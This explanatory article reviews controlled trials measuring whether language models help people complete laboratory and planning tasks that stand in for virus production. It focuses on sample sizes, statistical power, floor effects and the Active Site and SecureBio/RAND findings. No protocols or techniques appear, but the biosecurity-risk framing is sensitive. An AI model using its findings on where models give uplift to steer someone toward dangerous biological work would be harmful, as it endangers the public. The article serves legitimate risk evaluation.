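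Three of the five people with o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would occur by chance about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 had finished. The paper reports that three people in the control group had finished by then, but its counts add up to two.

Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so that everyone would complete as much of the procedure as possible. This helped show where people had trouble, but it probably made the two groups more alike. The pilot was better at revealing practical problems than at comparing the groups. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT with audio and video kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The final version avoided this, but some users said its long answers slowed them down.

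### The 153-person laboratory trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues gave novices eight weeks to teach themselves five laboratory tasks. Three of these formed a core sequence that stood in for the hands-on work of producing a virus. The researchers registered their main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial began. The assessors did not know which group's work they were judging.

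In the model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The difference was not significant, but nine successes in total were too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters.

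The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They chose their sample size assuming that 18.8% would finish without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rate they saw in the internet-only group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial with 153 people can therefore have too little statistical power, as OpenAI's did, if the task is too hard.

To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions are right. If 20% of people can do a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is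 that 28% could do it with language models, with an interval of 15% to 52%.

This is the most informative figure from the trial, even though the researchers planned the analysis only after seeing how few people had succeeded. It suggests a modest gain and makes a very large one unlikely. But it doesn't rule out a doubling, which would matter a great deal if the task were a real obstacle to an attack.

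People with language models also got further through the tasks. Their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Like the nine out of ten comparisons in OpenAI's study, these results aren't independent, because people had to pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones. When the researchers analyzed each task as a whole, they estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% that models helped people progress.

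Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to the models became less likely to think the models were helping, while those without access became more likely to think the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, suggests that the models' advice was partly to blame for the novices' failure in the trial. Some readers took that failure as proof that practical skill is the main barrier, given the models' extensive knowledge of biology. The researchers examined chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks, which began with a planning step at a computer. Participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set and a suitable method for combining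 them.

According to the original records, 56 people in the model group asked for the correct materials, but only 12 completed the task. Many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials, so the gap was not simply a failure of laboratory skill. The notebooks showed that 27 people in the model group used the wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 people started the laboratory work with a plan that could succeed.

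The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The higher figure may overstate the novices' ability, because people who planned correctly were probably also more careful or more able than the rest. Even so, over half of those who asked for materials failed before their laboratory skills could affect the outcome.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of mid-2025 made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and were worse at answering badly written questions. They think a new trial might find more uplift. This is plausible for tasks that involve a lot of planning, but better advice won't necessarily help someone whose technique is poor.

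The reanalysis also helps explain why two trials with models from the same period had such different results. Zhang and colleagues gave people precise questions that they could pass on to a model, and the right answers were often among the options. Active Site gave people only a goal, so they had to work out what to ask, notice wrong answers and then do the work by hand.

Some of the contrast comes from different success rates without a model. If 5% of people succeed unaided, a model can multiply that rate by up to 20. If 55% succeed unaided, as in Active Site's easiest core task, the rate can't double. The 4.16 is also probably a ratio of odds, while the 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that models are three times as helpful at a computer as in a laboratory.

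### When nearly everyone scores zero

Developers still run trials that are too small and too hard. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a trial of the company's new model with ten people per group, most of whom scored zero. This is a floor effect, in which a task is so hard that people get the lowest score with or without help. The average then depends on one or two unusual people, as it did in this trial.

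A floor effect can hide real help, because someone who goes from understanding nothing to understanding half of what they need may still score zero. In a pass-or-fail trial with ten people per group, at least four people in the model group would have to pass for the result to be significant at the 5% level, even if nobody in the other group passed.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* advises researchers to choose a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. This leaves plenty of room for a gain, but Active Site's trial shows that such a task may also be too hard for people who have AI. The paper's better suggestion is to divide the task into segments and let people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. That would give researchers data on every participant and avoid the problem with OpenAI's missed-step rule.

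### Why GPT-4's result can't stand for current models

| Trial | Sample | Comparison | Task | Date of models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three in the main analysis | Chatbot plus internet, or internet alone | Complete written plans | 2023 | 0.22 points lower out of 9 with a chatbot, not significant |
| OpenAI | 50 experts and 50 students | GPT-4 plus internet, or internet alone | Five short written tasks | 2023 | Accuracy 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 for students, not significant after correction |
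| Los Alamos pilot | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1 plus internet, or internet alone | Laboratory work | Late 2024 | 3 of 5 finished at the first attempt, against 1 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several models plus internet, or internet alone | Questions and coding | First half of 2025 | About 17% accuracy, against 5% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Several models plus internet, or internet alone | Laboratory work | Mid-2025 | 5.2% finished the core sequence, against 6.6%; estimated ratio of 1.42 for a typical task |
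| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 people | Beam, or the AI model Kimi K3 | Test of biological weapons risk | 2026 | Not significant, with most people scoring zero |

The table doesn't show a trend over time, because the participants and tasks changed along with the models. But the later trials give reasons not to apply OpenAI's result to a current model. The GPT-4 that OpenAI tested couldn't browse the web or analyse data. By 2025, novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues could ask a model to search the web and write a detailed research report, and could check one model's answers against another's. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models stopped making some serious errors between mid-2025 and 2026, so a result for a 2023 model is very weak evidence of what a 2026 model would do.

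Experts recruited now would probably also have much more practice with language models than those in OpenAI's study had, although neither OpenAI nor Active Site found clear evidence that experienced users gained more from using a model.

Newer models' scores on biology tests can't be used to update the 2024 result either. Active Site's researchers chose models that did well on such tests and still saw no increase in the share of people who finished the core sequence. Learning how much a current model helps people requires testing people with that model. The most recent trial in the table that used the internet as its baseline ended in August 2025.
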